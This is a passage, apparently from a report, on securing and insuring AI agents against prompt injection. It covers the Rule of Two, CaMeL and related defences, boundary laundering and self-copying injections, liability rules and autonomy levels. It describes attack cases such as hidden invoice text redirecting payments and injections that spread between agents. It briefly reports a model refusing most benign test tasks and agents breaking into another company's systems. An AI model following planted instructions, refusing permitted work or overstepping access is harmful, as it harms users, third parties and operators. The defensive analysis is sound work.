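An agent's blast radius also includes whatever other agents do in response to it. In the Australian scenario, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An operator can find the affected agents by starting with one agent, adding every agent that acts on what it writes, and doing the same for each added agent until the list stops growing. Even an agent that only summarises newsletters has $20,000 a day in payments within its blast radius if the procurement agent reads its summaries.

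### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The number of possible tool pairs grows from ten with five tools to 190 with twenty, so an operator needs a quicker way to find dangerous combinations than checking every pair. The developer Simon Willison uses the term *lethal trifecta* for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content to make the agent collect the private data and send it to the attacker.

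Planted instructions can make an agent leak secrets if it reads untrusted content, has access to private data, and can send information out. Removing any one of these three conditions prevents this kind of theft. An agent that reads only trusted files should receive no planted instructions, and one with no private data has nothing secret to leak. Stopping an agent from sending information out is hard, because even fetching a web page can leak a secret.

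Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in 2025, also covers harmful changes. It says that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should have a person or another reliable check overseeing it. The procurement agent has all three, but its operator could split it into one agent that reads suppliers' emails and contracts and another that makes payments without reading anything from outside. Each agent would satisfy the rule on its own. But if the first writes free-form instructions for the second, those instructions can include an attacker's text, and the two agents together still have all three properties. The operator therefore has to apply the rule to the whole group, or limit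 what passes between the agents to something like an invoice number. The same problem arises when an agent reads untrusted text in one session, saves it to memory, and gets access to private data in the next.

The rule also permits some agents that can cause large losses. An agent that reads strangers' messages and issues refunds but cannot access private data has only two of the properties, yet thieves can still trick it into paying them. It therefore also needs spending caps.

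McKerchar, who works for the security company Sophos, calls the trifecta "the architectural cost of usefulness", because people mostly want agents that can read their data, understand outside information and act on it. If that is right, many operators will keep all three properties and need another way to separate untrusted text from dangerous actions.

### Keeping the planner away from the data

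In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input should not be able to trigger a consequential action. They describe six ways to approach this, all of which limit what the agent can do.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
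| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger a listed action, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan-then-execute | The agent fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | Change the contents of an email it sends |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Have the attacker's own document misclassified |
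| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another with no tools reads outside text | Change the values used in the plan |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a program that other software runs | Change the values used in the program |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's wording before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

In the dual LLM pattern, the planner receives the user's request but no untrusted text. Suppose a user asks the agent to send a brochure to the address in a customer's letter. The planner calls a *quarantined* model to find the address. This model reads the letter but has no tools. It returns the address to ordinary software, which stores it under a label such as VAR1. The planner then requests an email to VAR1 without receiving the address, which the software fills in when it sends the message.

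The planner never reads the letter, so an instruction in it can't make the planner send a different file or take another step. But the attacker can still provide a false address. That hardly matters for a brochure, but for a payment the operator would also need a list of approved recipients.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2025, develops this into a full system using the code-then-execute pattern. If a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to John Doe, CaMeL works roughly like this.

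1. The planner sees the request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program to read the calendar, have the quarantined model format the entries, and email the result to John Doe.
2. Separate software runs the program and stores the calendar entries where the planner can't see them.
3. The quarantined model formats the entries, again without access to any tools.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks where the values came from against the operator's policies. One policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone without permission to read it.

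A planted instruction in the calendar can change the text of the email, but it can't add a recipient or another step. If the program's next action depends on whether a meeting is cancelled, false data can change which action it takes. The design guarantees that outside text can't introduce an action that the planner didn't write into the program. That guarantee depends on the software tracking where values came from, and researchers have found indirect cases that the existing code misses.

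In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on an adapted version of AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. They divided each task between a coordinating agent and two to four helpers, and ran CaMeL on every agent. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks even without an attack, so its completion figures cover only the other 45.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL |
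|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

On average, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were the easiest to attack, completed about half as many tasks with CaMeL. Stronger models generally had smaller drops in task completion. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, Fable 5's completion rate fell from 88.4% to 67.0%.

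Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected result can try something else, but CaMeL can follow only the paths in its program. Sometimes a helper couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued as if the dates matched.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) compared ten defences against attacks that adapt to the target. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Attacks worked best when the user let outside content determine the agent's actions, for example by asking it to do everything on an online to-do list. CaMeL is poorly suited to such requests because its planner can't write the program without reading the list.

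Whether CaMeL is worth its cost depends on how much a compromise could cost. With GPT-5.5, it made another 13.4% of tasks fail. If a person can finish each of those for $8, CaMeL costs about $1.07 per task. The shop's refund agent ordinarily loses about one cent per conversation to thieves, so caps suit it much better. For an agent whose compromise would cost $1 million, CaMeL would pay for itself by preventing about one compromise per million tasks. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the test without CaMeL, but the attacks were a fixed set, so its compromise rate against determined attackers could easily be higher than one per million tasks.

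Few operators can buy such a system yet. McKerchar wrote that no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL or the dual LLM pattern.

### Access rules that an agent can't change

An operator can also set standing rules about which information may lead to which actions. Under *mandatory access control*, a central policy sets what each user and program may do, and none of them can override it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents with a system called SEAgent.

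Ji and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a smart home. A guest leaves a message telling the agent to open the front door, and the owner later asks it to read out recent messages. They found that this kind of attack remained practical against a model that its developers had trained to resist injections. SEAgent labels each agent, tool and database with its security properties and tracks how information flows between them. Before each action, it checks the path against the policy and then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user. A policy could require the owner's approval to open the door whenever the agent has just read a guest's message.

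SEAgent stopped every attack in the benchmarks and completed about as many tasks as an agent with no protection. An earlier design that isolated each tool reduced task success by up to 34%. SEAgent probably reduces task success less than CaMeL does, because the agent can still change its plan as long as it avoids forbidden paths. But the operator has to label everything correctly and anticipate the dangerous paths. SEAgent also depends on the tools being trustworthy, and it was tested on fixed collections of attacks.

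Writing rules for every task by hand takes work, so other systems have a model derive them from the user's request. If a user asks how much they spent in March, such a system might let the agent read transactions but not make payments. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei et al., 2026) reports a flaw in this method. When a conversation gets too long, the agent's software replaces earlier messages with a model-written summary. In two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, the software inserted all 1,108 automatic summaries recorded in the study as if the user had written them.

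When a model writes an agent's permission rules from a summary of the conversation, an attacker's text can end up shaping those rules. In one test, the user named an account for the rent, and a planted notice gave a different one. The software then summarised the conversation, and the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Rules derived from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one rule-writing model and 59% with another, while rules derived from the user's own words never allowed it.

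Deriving the rules once at the start and keeping them would avoid the problem, but then the agent completed only 12% of later tasks, compared with 68% when it derived new rules for each request. Better summaries wouldn't fully solve it either. Fei and colleagues prove that for any system that sees only the text,

chance of accepting a genuine record − chance of accepting a forged one ≤ TV

where TV is the same distance that Pant and colleagues used to measure how far trusted and untrusted text overlap. If a forged notice looks exactly like a genuine one, TV is zero, so the system must accept both equally often.

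The solution is to record who wrote each message. Fei and colleagues' software marks the user's messages with a cryptographic code when they arrive and derives the rules only from those messages, while the agent still works from the summary. No attack succeeded in 40 test runs. An attacker can still make the check fail, and the software then blocks every action until someone fixes the problem.

### Secure agents can still compromise each other

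Agents that are individually secure can still pass on an attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent gives work to a database agent and a notification agent, all running CaMeL. A user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

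The planners in the database agent and the coordinating agent never received this instruction. But the coordinating agent's program sent the notification agent a message that read "Send this summary to Julie", followed by the summary. The notification agent treated the whole message as coming from its user. Its planner read the planted instruction in the summary and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

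Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another. It explained every attack that still succeeded in their benchmark when each agent ran CaMeL. They also prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, securing each agent separately can't guarantee that such a system is secure once any of its tools returns untrusted data.

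Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction, which can't depend on anything a tool has returned, and data, which the receiving agent's planner can't read. This stopped every attack in the test. GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, from 73.2% to 66.0%, while Fable 5's stayed at 84.4% on the tasks it didn't refuse.

### A thousand agents in twenty cells

Suppose a firm has 1,000 support agents that each serve 200 customers, and they all use the same key to a database of 200,000 customer records. Each agent has a one in 10,000 chance a month of leaking the key. The firm should expect a leak about every ten months, and each leak exposes every record.

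The firm could divide the agents into 20 *cells* of 50, with a separate key for each cell's 10,000 records. Each agent would be just as likely to leak its key as before, so there would still be a theft about every ten months, but each theft would expose 10,000 records instead of 200,000. This assumes that thieves get the keys from the agents. If the firm stores all 20 keys in one place, someone who breaks into it can still get all 200,000 records.

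Short-lived keys reduce the loss further. An attacker who can copy 2,000 records an hour would need five hours to take a whole cell's records. A key that expires after one hour limits the theft to 2,000. But an attacker who still controls the agent can wait for it to receive the next key, so the firm must also be able to stop the agent.

The firm could also avoid giving agents keys. McKerchar describes a setup in which an agent requests an action by name and a separate program adds the key. If the agent can choose where the request goes, an attacker can have it sent to their own server and collect the key. The separate program should therefore fix the destination too, so that the agent chooses only the action and its details. A compromised agent can still misuse the actions it is allowed to request, but the attacker can't use the key elsewhere.

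Cells don't help against an attack on the model that all the agents share. Suppose an attacker sends the same message to all 1,000 agents and it compromises 500 of them, or about 25 in each cell. The attacker can then reach all 200,000 records, just as with a single shared key.

If each agent can read only the record of the customer it is serving, the same attack exposes 500 records. If the attacker sent the messages from customer accounts they had opened themselves, those records are the attacker's own. Least privilege for each conversation therefore protects the firm in both cases, while the cells protect it only against a stolen key.

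Running different models in different cells adds only limited protection, since attacks that beat a strong model often work on others. Cells are more useful when the firm changes models, because it can try the new model in one cell first and limit the damage if that model is easier to manipulate. Cells can also provide a warning if attacks arrive one cell at a time, as long as an alarm in one cell tightens the limits in all of them.

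### Injections that copy themselves

An injection can also spread by making an agent repeat it to others. McKerchar ranks injections by how far they spread. The mildest disappear when the session ends. Others stay in an agent's memory, pass to another agent in a message, or enter a shared database where any agent may read them.

Researchers have shown that injections can copy themselves. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated Morris II, in which an email made an AI assistant include the attacker's instructions in its replies, spreading those instructions to other assistants. In 2025 Johann Rehberger demonstrated AgentHopper, which used planted text to make coding agents run a program that copied the text into a developer's other projects.

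An agent can also pass on an injection without being instructed to. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked an agent for feedback on Dora's website, which contained an instruction to send a suspicious link to Alice. The agent sent the link and also included the whole instruction in its feedback to Dora. If Dora had an agent reading her messages, it would have received the attack too. Multi-CaMeL protects the agents inside the system from such text, but the text could still leave the system as data and reach someone else's agent.

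A simple model borrowed from epidemiology shows when an injection will keep spreading:

R = agents that each compromised agent messages × chance that each one obeys and passes it on

If R, the average number of agents that each compromised agent goes on to compromise, is below 1, the outbreak dies out after compromising 1 ÷ (1 − R) agents on average. With 20 recipients per agent and a 3% success rate, R is 0.6 and the average outbreak reaches 2.5 agents. But an injection that has worked once is likely to work again on the same model, as Gray Swan's replays showed. If it works half the time, R is 10, and an outbreak could reach most of a fleet of 1,000 agents in three or four steps.

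That estimate is pessimistic, because a self-copying injection has to make the agent both do the harm and repeat the injected text accurately, and a summary may leave out part of that text. If agents in different cells couldn't exchange messages or share a memory, an outbreak with a single starting point could reach at most 50 agents. Limiting the number of messages within a cell would hardly help, because at a 50% success rate each agent would have to message fewer than two others to keep R below 1. It is more practical to limit what the messages can contain, for example to an order number and a yes or no, which leaves no room for an instruction.

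Attackers show little sign so far of using self-copying injections. Trout and colleagues knew of them only from demonstrations, and McKerchar calls prompt injection in general "still mostly theory" because the best-known examples come from researchers. But he cites a Google study of public web pages that found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025. Operators are also connecting more agents to one another, which raises R even if attackers' methods stay the same.

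## Who pays when a manipulated agent causes a loss?

A loss budget restrains an operator only if the operator pays for the losses. The shop with the refund agent has no reason to raise its cap from $200 to $300, which would save $800 a month in reviews but could add as much as $1,000 in losses. Suppose an insurer covers half the losses and charges the same premium whatever the cap. Even in the worst case, the shop then bears only $500 of the extra loss and gains $300 a month, so it raises the cap, and the insurer loses up to $500 a month. Economists call this *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risk when someone else pays for part of the damage.

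The model's developer, the operator and the bank can each reduce the losses from a manipulated agent, but each has much less reason to do so if another party pays. Liability rules therefore affect how many compromises happen as well as who bears the losses.

### What happens after a card theft

When a thief shops online with a stolen credit card number, the bank usually takes the money back from the merchant through a *chargeback*, and the merchant usually pays a fee too. If the merchant asked the bank to verify the buyer, card rules generally leave the loss with the bank.

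Card networks have used liability rules to change behaviour. When they introduced chip cards, they made whichever party had not adopted the chip pay for certain counterfeit fraud. Wagman (2026) says in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that this created a powerful incentive to upgrade.

American law protects the cardholder through two different regulations, which popular accounts often confuse.

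| | Credit card (Regulation Z) | Debit card or bank transfer (Regulation E) |
|---|---|---|
| Most a customer can lose to unauthorised use | $50 | $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of noticing, $500 if later, and potentially everything a thief takes once 60 days have passed since the bank sent a statement showing the theft |
| When a payment counts as authorised | The person who made it had real or apparent authority to use the card | The customer gave that person the card or login and hasn't told the bank to stop accepting their instructions |
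| Goods that don't match the order | The customer can dispute the charge | The regulation gives no such right |

The card networks protect cardholders more than the law requires. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) notes that they free cardholders from all liability for unauthorised payments and add chargeback rights, which merchants fund through their card fees. It warns that agents looking for lower fees may use newer payment methods, such as digital tokens, that lack these protections.

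### A purchase the user only half authorised

Unlike the victim of a stolen card, who authorised nothing, a customer whose agent follows a planted instruction did authorise the agent to pay, though not to make that payment. Under Regulation E, the bank can argue that the customer gave the agent their login, and the Consumer Bankers Association warns that customers may therefore be liable for their agents' mistakes. For a credit card, the bank can argue that the agent had apparent authority, much like an employee who borrows the company card for one purchase and uses it for another.

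The customer has a reasonable reply when an attacker is involved. Software has no legal personhood in the United States, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains, so a court has to decide which person made the payment. The customer gave access to the company that runs the agent but not to the attacker, so they can argue that the attacker made the payment without authorisation. The official commentary on Regulation E also counts a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the customer's card or login by fraud. This argument is fairly strong when planted text redirects a payment to a thief, but it doesn't help when the agent misreads a request and buys the wrong laptop.

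Banks have tried to settle this question in their contracts. In November, Citi (2026) added a section to its online user agreement that treats anything a customer's outside AI agent does as authorised by the customer. If the agent leaks the customer's login, Citi also treats anything others do with that login as authorised, and it disclaims any duty to investigate. Wells Fargo is milder, warning customers in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) that it may treat an AI tool's requests as their own.

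These terms may not hold against consumers. American law doesn't let a bank's contract waive a consumer's rights under Regulation E, which requires banks to investigate reported errors. Citi's clause on agents that exceed their authority makes an exception for applicable law. The leaked login looks like Citi's weakest case, because the customer never gave it to the thief. In *Banks warn customers*, Mark (2026) counts six major banks that have changed their terms and describes the conflict with Regulation E as unsettled. Regulators are examining banks' liability policies for agents, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

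However, Regulation E protects only consumers. Citi's agreement also covers sole proprietors and small businesses, so a small firm whose agent pays its suppliers from a Citi account has much less legal protection.

Even with a clear rule, the parties would still argue about what happened. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a person who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. All three records are accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. A Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require such agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users, but would not expressly require records that link all the companies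 involved. The signed mandates in Google's payment protocol can provide part of that link if everyone involved in the purchase checks them.

### Britain and the EU

*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary by Arzu Abbasova for the defence and security think tank RUSI, applies British law to the case of a very small business that lets an agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that gives new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster.

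If a manipulated agent makes a payment, the business could try to get the money back from its bank. Banks must refund unauthorised payments, but British law lets customers consent to payments in advance, so the bank can argue that the business consented when it set up the agent. Abbasova argues that permission to pay known suppliers using verified bank details is narrower than permission to choose whom to pay. The rules don't specify which permission a customer grants by setting up an agent.

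The other route covers *authorised push payment fraud*, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to refund victims up to £85,000 within five days, according to Sakharova in *The PSR’s new fraud refund rules*. Very small businesses and charities also qualify. But the rules apply only when fraudsters "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived software. The bank could therefore argue that this refund doesn't apply, and that the other doesn't either because the payment was authorised.

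Regulators could close the gap by treating a deceived agent as a deceived customer. The law firm Freshfields (2026) suggests that the existing refund rules might indicate how regulators would allocate such losses. Under those rules, the bank can withhold an excess of up to £100, and the sending and receiving banks split the rest equally. If the invoice was for £900 and the bank withheld the full £100, the business would lose £100, each bank would lose £400, and the agent's developer would lose nothing.

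That would give both banks a reason to question unusual payees. But a business that keeps a list of verified bank details would save only £100 per fraud instead of £900, and the developer would have no new reason to improve the model. The Payments Association (2026) makes a similar complaint about ordinary scams, that the refund rules apply at the moment of payment although many scams begin earlier, on platforms outside banking. According to Callsign's *Agentic banking has already arrived and your fraud stack can't see it*, British losses to this kind of fraud rose 19% to £576.4 million in 2025, the first full year of mandatory refunds. Fraudsters may have tried harder, so the rise doesn't show that refunds made customers careless.

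The EU's lawmakers agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025, though payment firms don't have to follow it yet. It will require banks to refund customers who were tricked by someone posing as their bank. That wouldn't cover the invoice case, because the fraudster posed as a supplier. Another provision is a more promising model. If an online platform leaves fraudulent content up after a warning, it will have to compensate the banks that refunded the victims. A similar rule for agents could let a bank recover its money from a developer that knew about a weakness and didn't fix it.

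### Everyone has a reason to pass the loss on

Banks argue they can't tell a manipulated agent from an obedient one, because both log in with valid details. Sunil (2026), in *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access*, reports that Morgan Stanley has begun blocking outside agents and that many banks are considering read-only access. Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, wants a person to authorise any money that leaves an account, and says the bank is working out who should be liable for payments that AI authorises.

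In September 2026, a group of banks including NatWest, ING and Capital One warned that shopping agents were developing faster than consumer protection. The banks found that consumers didn't know whether anyone would protect them or whom to ask for help, according to *美银等多家银行警告* (2026), a report by the Chinese finance site 金融界. They also warned that agents might steer people towards payment methods with weaker protection. The banks earn fees from cards, so they have an interest in this argument, but the Consumer Bankers Association's concern about newer payment methods suggests the risk is real.

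Merchants usually pay when a customer disputes a card payment, even if they shipped what the agent ordered. The law firm Ashurst expects agents' mistakes to cause more refunds and chargebacks, and another firm, Hogan Lovells, says dishonest customers could use agents to automate false refund claims. A merchant can't easily tell whether an agent was manipulated or the customer regrets the purchase and is blaming the agent.

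Agent makers mostly limit their liability. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, requires the user to approve every purchase. According to Wagman, its terms make merchants responsible for delivery and returns, and users can still dispute card charges as usual. Hua and colleagues report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 terms for business customers capped liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. If the shop pays $500 a month for its model, it could normally recover at most $6,000, while the three-day burst without a daily cap would cost it $120,000.

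Consumers have the least power to change these terms. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* passes on the advice to give an agent a separate account with a small balance, which caps what the agent can spend. It reports that American Express is the only credit card provider that covers incorrect purchases by AI.

In November, a New York enforcement attorney argued at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). This would put the cost on the party best able to improve the model. But if providers covered every loss, users would have little reason to set tight spending limits, and providers would probably impose them on everyone.

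Wagman suggests asking which party can prevent the harm most cheaply. If a manipulated agent pays someone outside the user's approved list, the payment service could have stopped the payment with a simple check, so the service should pay. If a planted instruction makes the agent overpay an approved shop, the list would not catch it, and the developer should pay because it can best reduce such failures. The user's spending cap limits what the developer can owe, so the developer can estimate its liability and insure against it. If the user never set a cap, the user should probably bear part of the loss.

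Those who write private standards are unlikely to agree on such a rule on their own because, as Wagman points out, each would prefer that someone else bear the loss. The law firm Ashfords writes in *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* that, as a result, each company may call itself a minor technical intermediary, until every contract assigns the loss to someone else. According to Digital Transactions (2026), public pressure is likely to matter, as it did when victims of bank transfer scams demanded refunds.

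### Insurance for agents

An operator can also insure against some of the loss, but ordinary business policies are becoming less reliable for this. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer WR Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for some other policies, covering any use of AI. Specialist cover is available from companies such as Munich Re, Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which tests agents before insuring them.

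An operator should check whether its crime insurance covers the deception of an agent. Crime policies often cover *social engineering fraud* only if an employee relied on a false instruction, so they may not pay if an agent relied on it instead. The British refund rules have the same gap.

Insurance can create moral hazard or reduce it, depending on what the insurer checks. With a 1% monthly chance of the three-day burst, the shop's expected loss from bursts is $1,200 a month without a daily cap and $180 with one. An insurer that checks for the cap can charge about $1,000 a month less when it is in place, giving the shop a good reason to install one. If the insurer doesn't check, the premium is the same either way, and the shop has little reason to accept the inconvenience of a cap. The insurer can also set a deductible, so that the shop pays the first part of each loss and still has a reason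 to prevent small thefts.

### Testing a promise against the records

An insurance claim normally requires an investigation, often using records that belong to the company that may have to pay. Hua and colleagues propose a verifiable insurance scheme intended to avoid disputes over claims. For example, a vendor might promise that its purchasing agent will pay only the 12 suppliers on a list.

1. The vendor registers the rule, the list and a fixed payout of, say, $200 on a blockchain, so it can't change them later. It also deposits a reserve to fund the payouts.
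2. Software around the agent records each payment request. After every record, it signs a *hash*, a short code that would change if anyone altered the records, and sends it to the customer.
3. A customer who notices a payment to a stranger files a claim and puts down a small bond.
4. The vendor has three days to produce the full records. If they are missing or don't match the codes, the customer wins.
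5. An independent verifier runs a program that compares each payee with the list. If one is missing from the list, the reserve pays the customer $200 and the bond is returned. Otherwise the vendor keeps the bond.

The verifier only has to compare names with a list. It doesn't have to decide whether someone manipulated the agent or whether the vendor was careless. The record keeping costs less than a cent per session.

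The scheme works best for promises of this kind. Hua and colleagues detected a violation in 93% of recorded prompt injections that had succeeded. They did worse on customer service tasks, where promises often depended on whether the customer had agreed to something in conversation, and caught only 18% of the runs that contained violations. Requiring agents to record such agreements in a fixed format raised the detection rate to 60%.

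The scheme also raises false alarms. Across all the tests, it found violations in 6.7% of runs that had none. In one case, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address in the request. The agent obeyed, but the address was not on the structured list, so the scheme counted a violation. A dishonest customer could trigger a false alarm deliberately and claim the payout.

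A customer could also plant an injection for their own agent. Hua and colleagues accept this because they think an agent should keep its promises whoever attacks it. But if 2% of injections succeed, a customer who tries one in each of 100 sessions can expect two payouts, totaling $400. These payouts give the vendor a strong incentive to improve the agent, but they also encourage strangers to attack it.

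The payout also has little connection to the loss. A customer who loses $5,000 still gets $200. All customers share one reserve, so if a single attack works on 50 agents and the reserve holds $2,000, ten customers get paid and the other 40 wait until the vendor adds money.

### When the victim is a stranger

Only someone registered in the session can claim under this scheme, which excludes the people with the strongest moral complaint. A shop that accepts shrinkage loses its own stock, but an operator that accepts a rate of compromise may be accepting that its agent will leak a stranger's medical history or send malicious software to another firm. The stranger didn't choose the agent, doesn't profit from it and had no say in the accepted rate. On this view, calling such harm an acceptable loss is a category mistake, because the operator has no right to accept a loss on someone else's behalf.

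The usual reply is that the operator can compensate the people it harms. That works reasonably well for stolen money, but victims of a leak often don't know that it happened or which company caused it. From the operator's side,

expected payment = harm × chance that the victims trace it to the operator

Suppose a leak of 10,000 records does $50 of harm to each person, or $500,000 in total, and victims trace only one such leak in ten to the operator. The operator expects to pay $50,000 per leak and will spend far too little on preventing them. A court could restore the incentive by awarding ten times the harm, but a firm with $200,000 in assets can't pay $5 million, so it has no financial reason to care about damage above what it owns.

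Mandatory insurance would compensate victims even if the party liable for the agent had no money. Most countries require drivers to insure against harm to others for the same reason. An insurer that has to pay for strangers' losses will also want to inspect the agent's permissions. However, such cover is hard to price because many agents can be compromised at once, and it doesn't help victims who never trace the leak to its source.

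*Strict liability* makes a party pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Victims then don't have to prove that a company's security was negligent, which is very hard without access to its records. Operators also have a reason to deploy fewer risky agents, because being careful doesn't remove their liability. The attacker is the main culprit but is usually anonymous, so either the operator or the victim has to bear the loss. Since the operator chose the risk and profits from it, strict liability for operators seems fair, especially if they can recover part of the cost from a developer whose model was unusually easy to manipulate.

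Current law provides only part of this. From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes producers strictly liable for defective software, including AI. It covers injury, damage to property and the destruction of personal data, but not purely financial losses or leaks of private information. European data protection law does let people claim compensation for a leak, unless the organisation that held their data proves it was in no way responsible. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) concludes that British law often leaves AI developers outside strict liability, so losses fall on users and payment firms. California's suit against OpenAI, which the Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026, concerns agents that broke into another company's systems without anyone manipulating them, so it may not settle who pays when an outsider is to blame.

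All these replies put a price on harm after it happens, and no payment can make up for some harms. The remaining reply is for the operator to set a separate limit on harm to outsiders, close to zero, and not raise it however much labour the agent saves. An operator can't show that it meets this limit by counting leaks. By the rule of three, it would need about three million tasks without a leak to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, and it would have to notice every leak. Instead, it has to remove the agent's ability to do the harm, for example by letting it read only the record of the customer it is serving and message only that customer.

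A budget of zero would prohibit almost every useful agent, since any agent that can send email might defraud someone. It would also prohibit human staff, who leak records and fall for scams too. If an agent leaks less often than the person it replaces, refusing to use it makes strangers worse off. But operators need to know both rates to make this argument, and few know either. They also have to compare the worst cases, because a deceived employee usually leaks some files, while one attack on a shared model can leak every file its agents can read.

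The comparison with driving doesn't fully answer the moral objection either. Drivers impose risks on one another and nearly everyone benefits from roads, but someone whose medical history leaks may get no benefit from the agent that leaked it. This is a good reason to require more of operators than of drivers, such as strict liability and narrow access for their agents in addition to insurance.

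## How much autonomy does a given compromise rate allow?

After setting an agent's caps and permissions, an operator still has to decide when a person should step in. An agent's *autonomy level* is how much it may do before someone must approve, review or take over. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. Its running example is an agent that helps someone research the economic impact of generative AI.

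| Level | User's role | How the research gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises a report on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two divide the work, and the user can edit or take over the agent's share |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, asking the user for advice along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires approval |
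| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off |

(In the first row, "operator" means a user who directs the work, not the business that deploys the agent.)

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on simple tasks. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which covers 30 agents, put chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Two of the browser agents, Browser Use's agent and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to intervene during a task. This is worrying because browser agents spend much of their time reading text from strangers.

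Singapore's government published a framework for AI agents in January 2026. According to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI), organisations should limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data from the start, and require human approval at defined checkpoints. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) adds that people must be able to override, intercept or review what the agent does.

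### Why a level alone says little about risk

Feng and colleagues describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It is highly autonomous because it may run all day without supervision, but it can do very little harm. An agent that has a bank login and asks before each payment is less autonomous but far more dangerous, since one careless approval could empty the account.

Approval doesn't make an action easier to undo. According to *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), reversibility depends on the tool and on how practical it is to roll the action back, whoever authorised it. Neighbouring autonomy levels can also carry almost the same risk. A level 4 agent that needs only a quick click of approval is little safer than a level 5 agent that does the same thing without asking.

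### A rule, tested on four agents

An operator therefore has to consider the level and the permissions together. A reasonable rule is to allow the highest level at which

- the expected loss fits the loss budget,
- the operator could survive losing the full exposure, and
- something other than the agent blocks or checks every irreversible action.

The first condition covers ordinary months and the second covers bursts. The third covers harm that money can't repair, including most harm to strangers.

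Suppose an operator runs four agents, and outsiders compromise each of them once a month. The operator takes three days to notice each compromise. The operator has budgeted $1,000 a month for each agent and could survive a single loss of $20,000. The buyer has the same limits as the office-supplies agent described earlier, $200 a day per supplier and $500 a day in total. The other amounts are invented.

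| Agent | Typical loss | Exposure | Irreversible actions | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader of public pages | $50 to correct a misleading summary | $1,000 | None | Observer |
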